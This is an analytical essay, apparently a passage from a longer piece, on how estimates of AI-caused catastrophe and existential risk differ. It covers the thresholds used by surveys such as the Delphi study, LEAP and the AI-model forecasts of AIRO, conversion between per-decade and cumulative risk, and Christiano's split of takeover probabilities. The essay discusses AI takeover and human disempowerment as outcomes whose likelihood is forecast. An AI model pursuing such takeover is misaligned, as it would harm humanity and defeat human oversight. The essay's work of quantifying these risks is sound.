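The estimated probabilities depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute asked experts to imagine a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. Forecasters of all views wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, which would make a larger disaster less likely.

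The experts also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, their median for 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. Some wrote that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI because it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster. A forecaster who therefore counts a war or a pandemic as AI-caused will report a higher curve than one who doesn't, even if both expect the same number of deaths.

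### Thresholds that mix deaths with other harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the full results of the survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated whichever of 24 risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

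The catastrophic level covers ten kinds of harm. An outcome has to meet the threshold for only one of them, such as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy, so it can be catastrophic without causing any deaths. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech.

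The survey's highest mean across experts was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The mean was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power and 16.6% for competition between developers. These four risks and false information had the highest average severity. Of all 24 risks, 18 had a mean of at least 10%.

These numbers shouldn't be added up, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they didn't ask for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

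The definition's thresholds are alternatives joined by "or", which summaries can easily obscure. The University of Queensland's announcement (2026) keeps the "or", listing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy and civil rights. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". That wording does not make clear that a run of cyberattacks causing $100 billion in losses but no deaths would also count.

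Such thresholds set an exchange rate between money and lives. The table shows the damage threshold divided by the death threshold for each of four questions.

| Question | Deaths | Or damage | Damage treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
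| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

An event will usually qualify through deaths when a threshold equates each death with a large financial loss, and more easily through damage when that loss is small. The Delphi study's damage-per-death rate is 20,000 times lower than LEAP's, so its experts could rate an outcome "catastrophic" for its financial loss even if they imagined far fewer than a million deaths. AIRO's risk estimates also count economic damage as equivalent to deaths, so AIRO has to choose a rate.

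One expert wrote that it would be hard for moderate safeguards to keep losses from AI discrimination in hiring, insurance and lending below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years without any single disaster. LEAP's question was about an "event", which makes it harder to count losses that build up slowly. Ordinary crime is not far from the threshold either. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

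Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the routes may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Mixed thresholds can also make it impossible to rank two probabilities from their definitions alone. A $10 billion accident without deaths meets the lower Metaculus threshold but not LEAP's, while an accident that kills 60 people and does little other damage meets only LEAP's. Since each threshold covers accidents that the other excludes, either could be more likely to be met, even if both counted only AI malfunctions and had the same deadline.

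### Why one panel gave 21.5% and another 0.3%

LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030. Experts in the Delphi study gave a mean probability of 21.5%, about 70 times as high, for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone over nearly the same period. One person could consistently hold both estimates because the severity thresholds are so far apart, but it is possible to estimate how much of the gap the thresholds explain.

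The best evidence comes from LEAP, because the same panel answered at two thresholds. Its experts gave a 62% chance to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031 (62% × 25%). Lowering the threshold raises LEAP's figure from 0.3% to about 16%, roughly 50 times, with the same experts and the same way of averaging them. This comparison is rough because the 16% multiplies two medians and the deadlines differ slightly.

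LEAP's lower threshold uses the same financial figure as the Delphi study's but sets its death threshold at 50 rather than a million, so the factor of 50 may be too high. A straight line between 16% at 50 deaths and 0.3% at 800 million, on a graph with logarithmic axes, gives a rough estimate of the effect of deaths alone. The line passes through about 1.5% at one million deaths, which is five times 0.3%. Nobody on the panel gave that number, and the true curve could bend. If the estimate is about right, the difference between one million and 800 million deaths explains a factor of five, and most of the remaining effect of the threshold comes from the other ways to qualify.

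LEAP's threshold is lower than the Delphi study's, but it leaves out intangible harm, so some events count only in the Delphi study. A global collapse of democracy, for example, would be catastrophic in the Delphi study even if it killed fewer than 50 people and cost less than $100 billion. Some of the study's results are hard to explain without intangible harm. Its experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions, and few of them can have been thinking mainly of a million deaths.

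The choice of average could matter almost as much. Suppose nine experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.3%. The mean is about 3%, ten times as high, because the 20% answer makes up most of the total. Saeri and colleagues report means, and their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a median from their panel might be well below 21.5%. Anyone can check this using their published data.

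The two panels also contain different people. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and asked them only about the risks they knew best. They acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried. For the 10% threshold by 2030, they cite earlier forecasting tournaments with estimates from 0.01% to 0.35%, a 35-fold range for the same threshold. A question's wording and conditions also affect the answers. The 21.5% estimate assumes no new safeguards and falls to 12% with practical ones, while LEAP's 0.3% carries no such condition.

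These factors multiply, so a factor of 50 for the threshold and 10 for the averaging would produce a gap of 500, but the actual gap is about 70. If the threshold accounts for a factor of 50, everything else adds a factor of only 1.4. If the averaging accounts for a factor of 10, the threshold and the choice of experts together account for only 7. The first split has better support because the factor of 50 comes from one panel's answers, while the factor of 10 comes from an invented example. Separating these effects properly would require asking one group about both thresholds and publishing the mean and median for each.

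### Catastrophe and recovery

Whether humanity recovers from a disaster depends on more than the number of deaths. Two disasters that each killed a billion people would both be global catastrophes by LEAP's definition. But if one left the survivors with working governments, technical knowledge and enough industry to rebuild, and the other permanently destroyed these, only the second would be an existential catastrophe.

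Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the two questions. They count three kinds of permanent loss: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be at least one of the three permanent losses. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then:

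P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term covers permanent losses in futures that include the catastrophe, and the second covers permanent losses in futures without it, such as gradual disempowerment. The formula holds whatever causes the loss, because every future with a permanent loss either includes the catastrophe or doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance, that humanity would avoid permanent loss after 80% of such catastrophes, and that permanent loss without a catastrophe has a 3% chance. The existential risk from catastrophes is then 10% × 20%, or 2%, and the total is 5%. A forecaster who tracked only mass death would report 10%, twice the existential risk, and would miss the 3% risk of permanent loss without a catastrophe, which is the larger part of the total. If better preparation raised Q, the 80% figure, to 95%, the risk from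 catastrophes would fall to 0.5% and the total to 3.5%, but the chance of mass death would still be 10%.

Converting LEAP's 2% for a global catastrophe by 2050 into a probability of existential catastrophe therefore requires two more numbers. The first term would be 1% if Q were 50% and 0.1% if Q were 95%. The second term could be larger than either figure. Somebody who expects AIs to take control peacefully and keep most of the universe's resources would put most of the risk in the second term, because that outcome wouldn't meet any death threshold.

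Estimating Q is harder than counting deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society which has not recovered by a certain date may still be able to. To call the loss permanent, a forecaster has to go beyond evidence of severe damage and explain why no realistic route to recovery remains, which makes the question difficult to settle on any fixed date. A forecaster can avoid the problem by asking only whether recovery has happened by the deadline, but that is a different event with a different probability.

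Forecasters could also go wrong by estimating the three losses separately and multiplying the results. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each one after a catastrophe. Multiplying gives 73%, but this assumes that the losses are independent. Q would be 90% if all three always happened together and 70% if no two ever did. Extinction and the collapse of civilisation share many causes, so Q could be well above 73%.

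Q can fall even as the world becomes safer. In the invented example, the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of 8 percentage points for catastrophes that humanity recovers from and 2 for those that cause permanent loss. Suppose new safeguards cut the first part to 2 points and the second to 1.5. Both kinds of catastrophe are now less likely, and the total chance drops to 3.5%. But Q drops from 80% to 57%, because the safeguards mostly prevent catastrophes that humanity would have recovered from.

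## Cumulative, per-decade and yearly risk

A forecaster with a single view of how dangerous AI is can report a small or a large probability, depending on how much time the forecast covers. Cumulative risk is the probability that an event happens before a deadline, so it never falls as the deadline moves later. Per-period risk is the probability that the event happens in a given year or decade if it has not happened before. People quote both as p(doom), and converting one into the other requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time.

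### Conversion at constant risk

The simplest assumption is that every period carries the same risk, p. The chance of getting through one period is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n periods in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative risk is the remainder:

P(n periods) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 10% per decade, the chance of getting through a century is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the cumulative risk is about 65%. Adding the ten risks together would overstate it as 100%, because the tenth decade's risk applies only if nothing happened in the first nine.

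Rearranging the formula gives the risk per period from a cumulative figure:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 5% risk over a century is 0.51% per decade, almost the same as dividing 5% by ten. Division becomes less accurate as the risk grows. A 65% risk over a century is 10% per decade, but dividing by ten gives only 6.5%.

| Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% |
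| 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% |

In December 2024 Hinton reportedly gave extinction a 10% to 20% chance within three decades, which is 3.5% to 7.2% per decade if the risk is constant. In September 2026 he accepted 10% within ten years. Hinton's estimate of the risk per decade therefore rose to between about 1.4 and 2.9 times its earlier level.

Per-decade rates also help compare forecasts with different deadlines. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, compares Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade with the 3% by 2100 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, and notes that Hubinger's is over three times as high. The gap in risk by 2100 must be at least that large, because Hubinger's estimate can't be lower for the longer period. If the risk is constant over time, the experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, and 10% is roughly 25 times that.

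### Risk that changes over time

Few forecasters believe that AI risk is constant. Hubinger, for one, considers present models low-risk and worries about later ones. Somebody who gives cumulative figures for two deadlines, P1 for the earlier and P2 for the later, has also implied a risk for the time between them:

Risk between the deadlines = (P2 − P1) / (1 − P1)

The risk between two dates, given that the event hasn't happened by the first, is the probability that it happens between them divided by the probability that it hasn't happened by the first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of the event by 2040 and 40% by 2060. The chance that it happens between those dates is 20%, and the chance of reaching 2040 without it is 80%, so the risk over those two decades is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. If the risk is the same in both decades, that is 13.4% per decade.

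Nuclear war shows why the change matters. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a study of nuclear risk and the lifetimes of civilisations, uses documented close calls to estimate a yearly risk of roughly 0.1% to 1% for a civilisation that keeps its weapons on high alert. Over a century, those rates compound to 10% to 63%. The study finds that the risk appears to have fallen substantially since the Cold War, though too few years have passed to say by how much. If it has fallen, projecting the Cold War rate forward would overstate the danger.

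### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models instead of people. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and allows only one model from each family. At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

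AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and its forecasts extend from six months ahead to 2100. It also forecasts smaller AI incidents, for which it treats $220 billion in damage as equal to 100,000 deaths. That works out to $2.2 million per death, which is between the rates in the Delphi study and the lower Metaculus question.

The table applies the two formulas to the forecasts of September 10, 2026. For AI-caused catastrophes from 2031 to 2050, for example, the risk is (6 − 0.47) ÷ (100 − 0.47), or 5.6% over two decades, which is 2.8% per decade.

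| Interval | AI-caused, cumulative at end | AI-caused, per decade | Any cause, cumulative at end | Any cause, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 1.4% | 19% | 2.4% |

In the models' estimates, the cumulative risk from AI doubles between 2050 and 2100, but the implied risk per decade falls by half. LEAP's experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the same three dates, which implies a flatter path of about 0.7%, 0.9% and 0.6% per decade.

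The 1.1% for the first interval averages years with very different risks. AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months was only 0.01%. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the risk in the following years must average about 0.14% a year, fourteen times as much. The estimated risk is also higher if AI improves quickly. When each model's estimate assumed that capabilities six months later would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the ensemble's risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

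AIRO updates every week, so a quoted figure needs a date. The launch figure was 6%, but Harford, writing a couple of weeks after Hubinger's post, reported an AI risk of less than 5% by 2050.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, which is some reason to take these forecasts seriously. But a test can only score questions that already have answers, and no person or AI model has a record of accurate forecasts for 2100.

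The per-decade figures are also uncertain because AIRO takes the median separately at each date. The resulting curve never falls, since no coherent forecaster's curve does, but it may not match any forecaster's beliefs. For example, if Ana gives 2% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, Ben gives 6% and 12%, and Cleo gives 6% for both dates, the median is 6% at both dates. That implies no risk after 2050, although Ana and Ben both expect some. If we first calculate each person's risk from 2050 to 2100, given that the event has not happened by 2050, we get 4.1%, 6.4% and zero, with a median of 4.1%.

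AIRO's models differ enough for this to matter. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is halfway between the middle two, so every model except Opus 5 must have given at least 4.5%. If the models rank differently in 2100, part of the apparent fall after 2050 could come from taking the median. AIRO publishes each model's forecasts separately, so anyone can repeat the calculation for each one.

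### Calendar deadlines and rolling deadlines

AIRO uses calendar deadlines, such as the end of 2030, which stay the same no matter when someone reads the forecast. Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, also used a calendar deadline in a warning to his family that he published in November 2026. He wrote that unless people deliberately and substantially slow down frontier AI, the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 is "similar to that of a coin toss", as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*.

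A headline can make even a calendar deadline ambiguous. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) shortened "before the end of 2030" to "by 2030", which some readers will take to mean the start of that year. If the risk is constant over time, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 implies about a 41% chance by the start of 2030. The headline also leaves out the condition about a slowdown.

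Jurkovic also gave a shorter-term estimate, a 5% to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. If this is roughly the same event as in his longer-term estimate, a constant yearly risk would give about a 17% chance by that date. Most of his range is lower, which suggests that he expects the risk to grow.

A rolling deadline, such as "the next decade" or "the next 100 years", depends on when the statement was made. The Delphi study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives probabilities "over the next five years". The experts answered in late 2025, so the period ends in 2030, but someone who reads the page in 2027 could think it ends in 2032.

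Rolling and calendar forecasts should also change differently over time. Suppose the risk stays at 10% per decade and nothing happens for five years. A forecaster who said "10% in the next decade" in September 2026 can repeat it in September 2031 without changing their mind. One who said "10% by September 2036" should say 5.1% in September 2031, because half the time has passed. If they still say 10%, they have almost doubled their estimate of the risk, to 19% per decade.

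### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

Hubinger's figure changed in this way within days. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), published in the newsletter Not-Ship, quotes his ">10% within the next decade" correctly, but three paragraphs later restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

The time from Hubinger's post to the end of 2030 is 4.3 years. If he meant exactly 10% over ten years, at constant risk, the chance by the end of 2030 would be:

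1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) = 4.4%

The newsletter's wording therefore more than doubles the risk for that period. At a constant yearly risk, 10% by the end of 2030 would mean 22% over the full decade. If Hubinger expects the risk to grow as systems improve, less than 4.4 of his 10 percentage points would fall before 2031, and the newsletter overstates the risk even more. His post gives no breakdown by year, so readers can't work out his figure for the end of 2030.

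Part of the confusion probably comes from the word "decade", which can mean the next ten years or the 2020s. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses both "within the decade" and "within the next decade" for his estimate. Coxon's post, which did refer to the end of the decade, was circulating at the same time. Less than two weeks after that post, the headline of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), attached the same percentage to the earlier date without saying whose estimate it was. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no deadline.

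Specialists make similar slips. The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for AIRO attributes to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, citing Axios, but he specified neither extinction nor a deadline in the Axios piece.

### Clocks that start when powerful AI arrives

Some forecasters start the clock when somebody builds powerful AI, as Christiano did when he gave probabilities for the ten years after that point. This separates how dangerous the technology is from how soon it will come. To compare such a forecast with AIRO's, one has to add beliefs about the arrival date. If D(s) is the probability of doom within s years of arrival, then:

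P(doom by year T) = sum over arrival years t of P(arrival in t) × D(T − t)

Arrivals after T contribute nothing, and the formula ignores any risk from weaker AI.

A hypothetical forecaster thinks powerful AI will arrive at the end of 2030, 2035 or 2045, or after 2100. They give a 20% chance of doom within ten years of its arrival, accumulating at two percentage points a year, and no risk after that. The table shows how much each arrival date adds to the calendar risk.

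| Arrival | Probability | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 30% | 3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| End of 2035 | 25% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| End of 2045 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% |
| After 2100 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 3% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 16% |

The 2.5% in the 2040 column, for instance, is a 25% chance of arrival at the end of 2035 multiplied by the 10% risk that builds up over the next five years. The same belief about danger, a 20% risk within ten years of arrival, gives figures from 3% to 16%, depending on the calendar deadline. A second forecaster who agreed about the danger but put every arrival date 20 years later would report 0% by 2050 instead of 13.5%. On a list of p(doom) figures, the first forecaster would look much more worried than the second, though they disagree only about dates.

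Treating AI risk as a constant yearly rate can therefore mislead people about the effect of a delay, because it implies that a year without powerful AI is as dangerous as a year with it. In the toy example, delaying each arrival by five years cuts the risk by 2040 from 8.5% to 3%, but leaves the risk by 2100 at 16%. The delay lowers the risk by 2100 only if people use the time to make the technology safer, or if it pushes some arrivals past 2100.

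The calendar risk in this example also rises and then falls. It is zero before 2031, 8.5% in the 2030s, 5.5% in the 2040s and 2.9% in the 2050s. Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive spreads the risk from a short dangerous period over several decades. AIRO's series, which starts low, rises and then falls, could have the same origin, but its published medians don't include the reasoning behind the models' estimates.

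### Risk without a deadline

A few people mean the chance that doom ever happens. If the risk per century stays above some fixed level, however small, this chance approaches 100% over time, so it no longer distinguishes a safe world from a dangerous one. It stays below 100% only if the risk per century shrinks fast enough. Suppose that risk is 20% in the first century and halves in every later one. The chance of surviving every century is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 65%, so the total risk over an unlimited future is about 35%.

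Very long horizons can also make a huge change in risk look tiny. Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming that 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that this calculation works only for cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long at constant risk, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who share Bostrom's concern put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, around a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad adds that people today have some influence over the risk in nearby centuries, but probably very little over the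 risk a million centuries from now.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" when it invents technology powerful enough to destroy itself. Some civilisations learn to limit that technology and become safe, while others perish. On this view, existential risk per period is high for some time and then, if humanity survives, drops permanently to a low level.

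People who think current existential risk is high are often attracted to the idea that it will later fall, and Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* show why. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at one in six, including one in 10 from unaligned AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses his other figures, including one in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. If the one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. A long future therefore depends on the risk falling, which Ord hopes will happen as humanity grows wiser.

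He warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, this means 3% to 30% over the century, or 0.3% to 3.5% per decade if the risk is constant. The post suggests that even this range is probably too narrow, and says it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes people misusing systems that obey them.

Other writers also often quote Ord's one in six as a risk "by 2100", but he published the book in 2020, so his 100-year period ends in 2120. At constant risk, the figure for 2100 would be 13.6%. Constant risk fits his AI estimate poorly, though, because most of the danger presumably comes after the arrival of AI able to outperform humans at almost every task. Ord gives roughly a one-in-two chance that such AI arrives this century, so his overall AI risk of one in 10 implies a risk of about one in five if it does.

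*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will later fall. People who consider today's risk high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Those who expect it to fall need to explain how humanity will learn to control technology that doesn't exist yet.

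Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom too vague to explain a large enough fall in risk. One of the virtues Ord hopes for is unity, because a united humanity would consider everyone's safety, while a single nation mainly considers its own. But if a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, it would take only 20 times as many people into account. For China or India, which each have over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than unity could explain.

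A more detailed argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model of existential risk. In the model, as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but has two main doubts. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about AI and engineered viruses blame technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Second, the model's result requires societies to spend the best possible amount on safety, though each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

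The length of the dangerous period, or "time of perils", matters as much as the level of risk. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's existential risk by a tenth, in a world where the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% per century afterwards. If the perils last two centuries, the action is worth about as much as 16 additional centuries of human life. If they last 20 centuries, it is worth less than half a century, because humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving them.

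These criticisms weaken a forecast about AI less than a claim about all existential risks. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. A forecaster can also believe that the danger of losing control to AI peaks within a few decades of its arrival without claiming that humanity will then be safe from everything else. If people find a reliable way to align advanced AI, that risk could fall sharply while the risk from engineered viruses stayed high. AIRO's forecasts suggest such a decline, but they concern the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, so they are weak evidence about existential risk in later centuries.

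### Yearly rates and safety limits

Regulators often express the risk they will tolerate from a technology as a rate per year. Converting a p(doom) to the same unit allows a rough comparison. *How It Could Go*, a set of charts by Globaia, does this for the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about one in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about one in 2,500. Globaia gives one in 10,000 a year as the tolerated risk for one existing dam. The experts' figure is four times that limit. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about one in 95 a year, or roughly a hundred times the limit.

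A 0.38% risk over most of a century sounds negligible. It is harder to dismiss when converted to a yearly rate, which is half the rate people accept for a dam, even though the loss would be every human life instead of some of those living downstream. Globaia's main chart also shows unconverted p(doom) figures beside the safety limits, a comparison Globaia calls only illustrative. The yearly conversion puts both on the same scale, but it works only for forecasts with a deadline. Globaia therefore doesn't convert the 10% figure from a large survey of AI researchers, whose question had no deadline, although one variant of that survey set a limit of 100 years.

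A yearly risk is easier to accept and to check for dams than for human extinction, even when the number is the same. A country with a thousand dams, each at the limit of one in 10,000 a year, should expect one to fail about every ten years. It can accept this because the rest of the country survives, repairs the damage and learns from the failure. Engineers can also check their estimates against the records of many dams over many years. Human extinction would leave no survivors to recover or learn, and there is no comparable record for checking estimates of its yearly risk.

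The risk in some years can also be much higher than the average. Suppose an expert who gives 3% by 2100 thinks the entire risk falls in one decade after powerful AI arrives. The risk would be about one in 330 a year in that decade, which is 30 times the dam limit instead of four times, and zero in every other year. Someone who planned around the average of one in 2,500 would take too few precautions in that decade and unnecessary ones for the rest of the century.

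## People who publish separate probabilities

In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed several people's estimates of AI risk and put the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10% to 20%. A month later Christiano published a set of estimates on LessWrong, the highest of which was 46%. The two figures cover different events, so they needn't conflict. Christiano decided to answer several versions of the question in one place after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had given on a podcast.

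### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

Christiano starts by distinguishing between dying and having a bad future, because AI systems could take over without killing everyone. He also distinguishes between dying from AI and dying soon after it arrives. AI might speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a more destructive kind of war, kills people a few years later. He wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI", though he doubts most people would find the distinction comforting.

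He then gives three totals and splits each one:

- He puts AI takeover at 22%. This consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build.
- He gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11% and other causes, such as war or terrorism, for 9%.
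- He gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy".

The three totals can't be added because the 46% includes the 22% and the 9%, and the 22% includes the 11% for deaths caused by takeover. Dividing the futures into non-overlapping groups makes this clearer.

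| Future | Probability | In the 22%? | In the 20%? | In the 46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any other takeover | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die within ten years, without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | No | No | Yes |

The chance of a takeover or mass death is the sum of the first three rows, 31%.

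A journalist who wanted Christiano's p(doom) could therefore have reported 20%, 22%, 31% or 46% without misquoting him. One reader noticed that most of the 46% isn't "from AI" in Christiano's own sense and asked what to call it. AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, and the other 24 come from things people might do to themselves or each other while technology changes very fast.

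Christiano mislabels one figure in his breakdown. When he adds up the 46%, he describes the 9% as "additional extinction probability", but a few lines earlier it was the chance that most humans die, by which he meant more than half. He told a reader that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were very similar when humans die for reasons other than takeover. A war that killed 60% of humanity would count toward the 9% but would be far from extinction.

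### Why 11 ÷ 22 is not the chance of death given takeover

Christiano gives 22% to takeover and 11% to mass death caused by takeover. The 22% has no time limit, while the 11% counts only deaths within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. A reader who had charted the breakdown noticed that the figures therefore don't imply that half of takeovers would kill most people. If AI systems took over in the fifth year and the human population then dwindled over half a century, the takeover would count toward the 22% but the deaths would not count toward the 11%.

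The true figure must therefore be at least 50%. The reader gave an example in which Christiano also believes there is a 3% chance of a takeover that kills most people after the ten years are up. The chance of mass death given takeover would then be:

(11% + 3%) ÷ 22% = 64%

Christiano told another reader that almost all of his takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. He didn't say when the deaths would happen, so the correction still applies. The 46% has a ten-year limit but includes the whole 22%, so if nearly all takeovers happen within ten years, that sum is only slightly too high.

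Christiano's breakdown doesn't give a separate probability for extinction. His probability for most people dying within ten years includes the cases where everyone dies, so extinction in that period can be at most 20% likely, which is 43% of the 46%. The same reader guessed that no more than 70% of these mass-death futures end in extinction, which would lower the maximum share to about 30%. Neither figure includes extinction after the ten years.

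### Precision and assumed effort

Christiano called the percentages best guesses and asked readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that number, let alone the others.

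Half a significant figure has no standard meaning, but a natural reading is half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. On that reading, 22% and 46% are too close to tell apart as measurements. The event given 46% must still be at least as likely as the one given 22%, because it includes it. With numbers this imprecise, the estimates are informative mostly for their structure, such as the judgement that takeover is only one of several ways to ruin the future.

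His estimates also account for people doing their best to prevent the danger. If nobody tried to avoid takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%, and if nobody ever tried, he would put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80% to 90%. He doubted that "no effort" is a fully coherent scenario, because companies want products that work and voluntary precautions are hard to separate from regulation.

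Another commenter gave 95% or more for what at first looked like the same condition, but this person was assuming that whatever governments and companies tried would be insufficient, which comes close to assuming the disaster. Some disagreement remained, because Christiano saw little reason to be confident that the problem would be hard to fix, but the difference between 50% and 95% exaggerates it.

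### Christiano's figures in 2026

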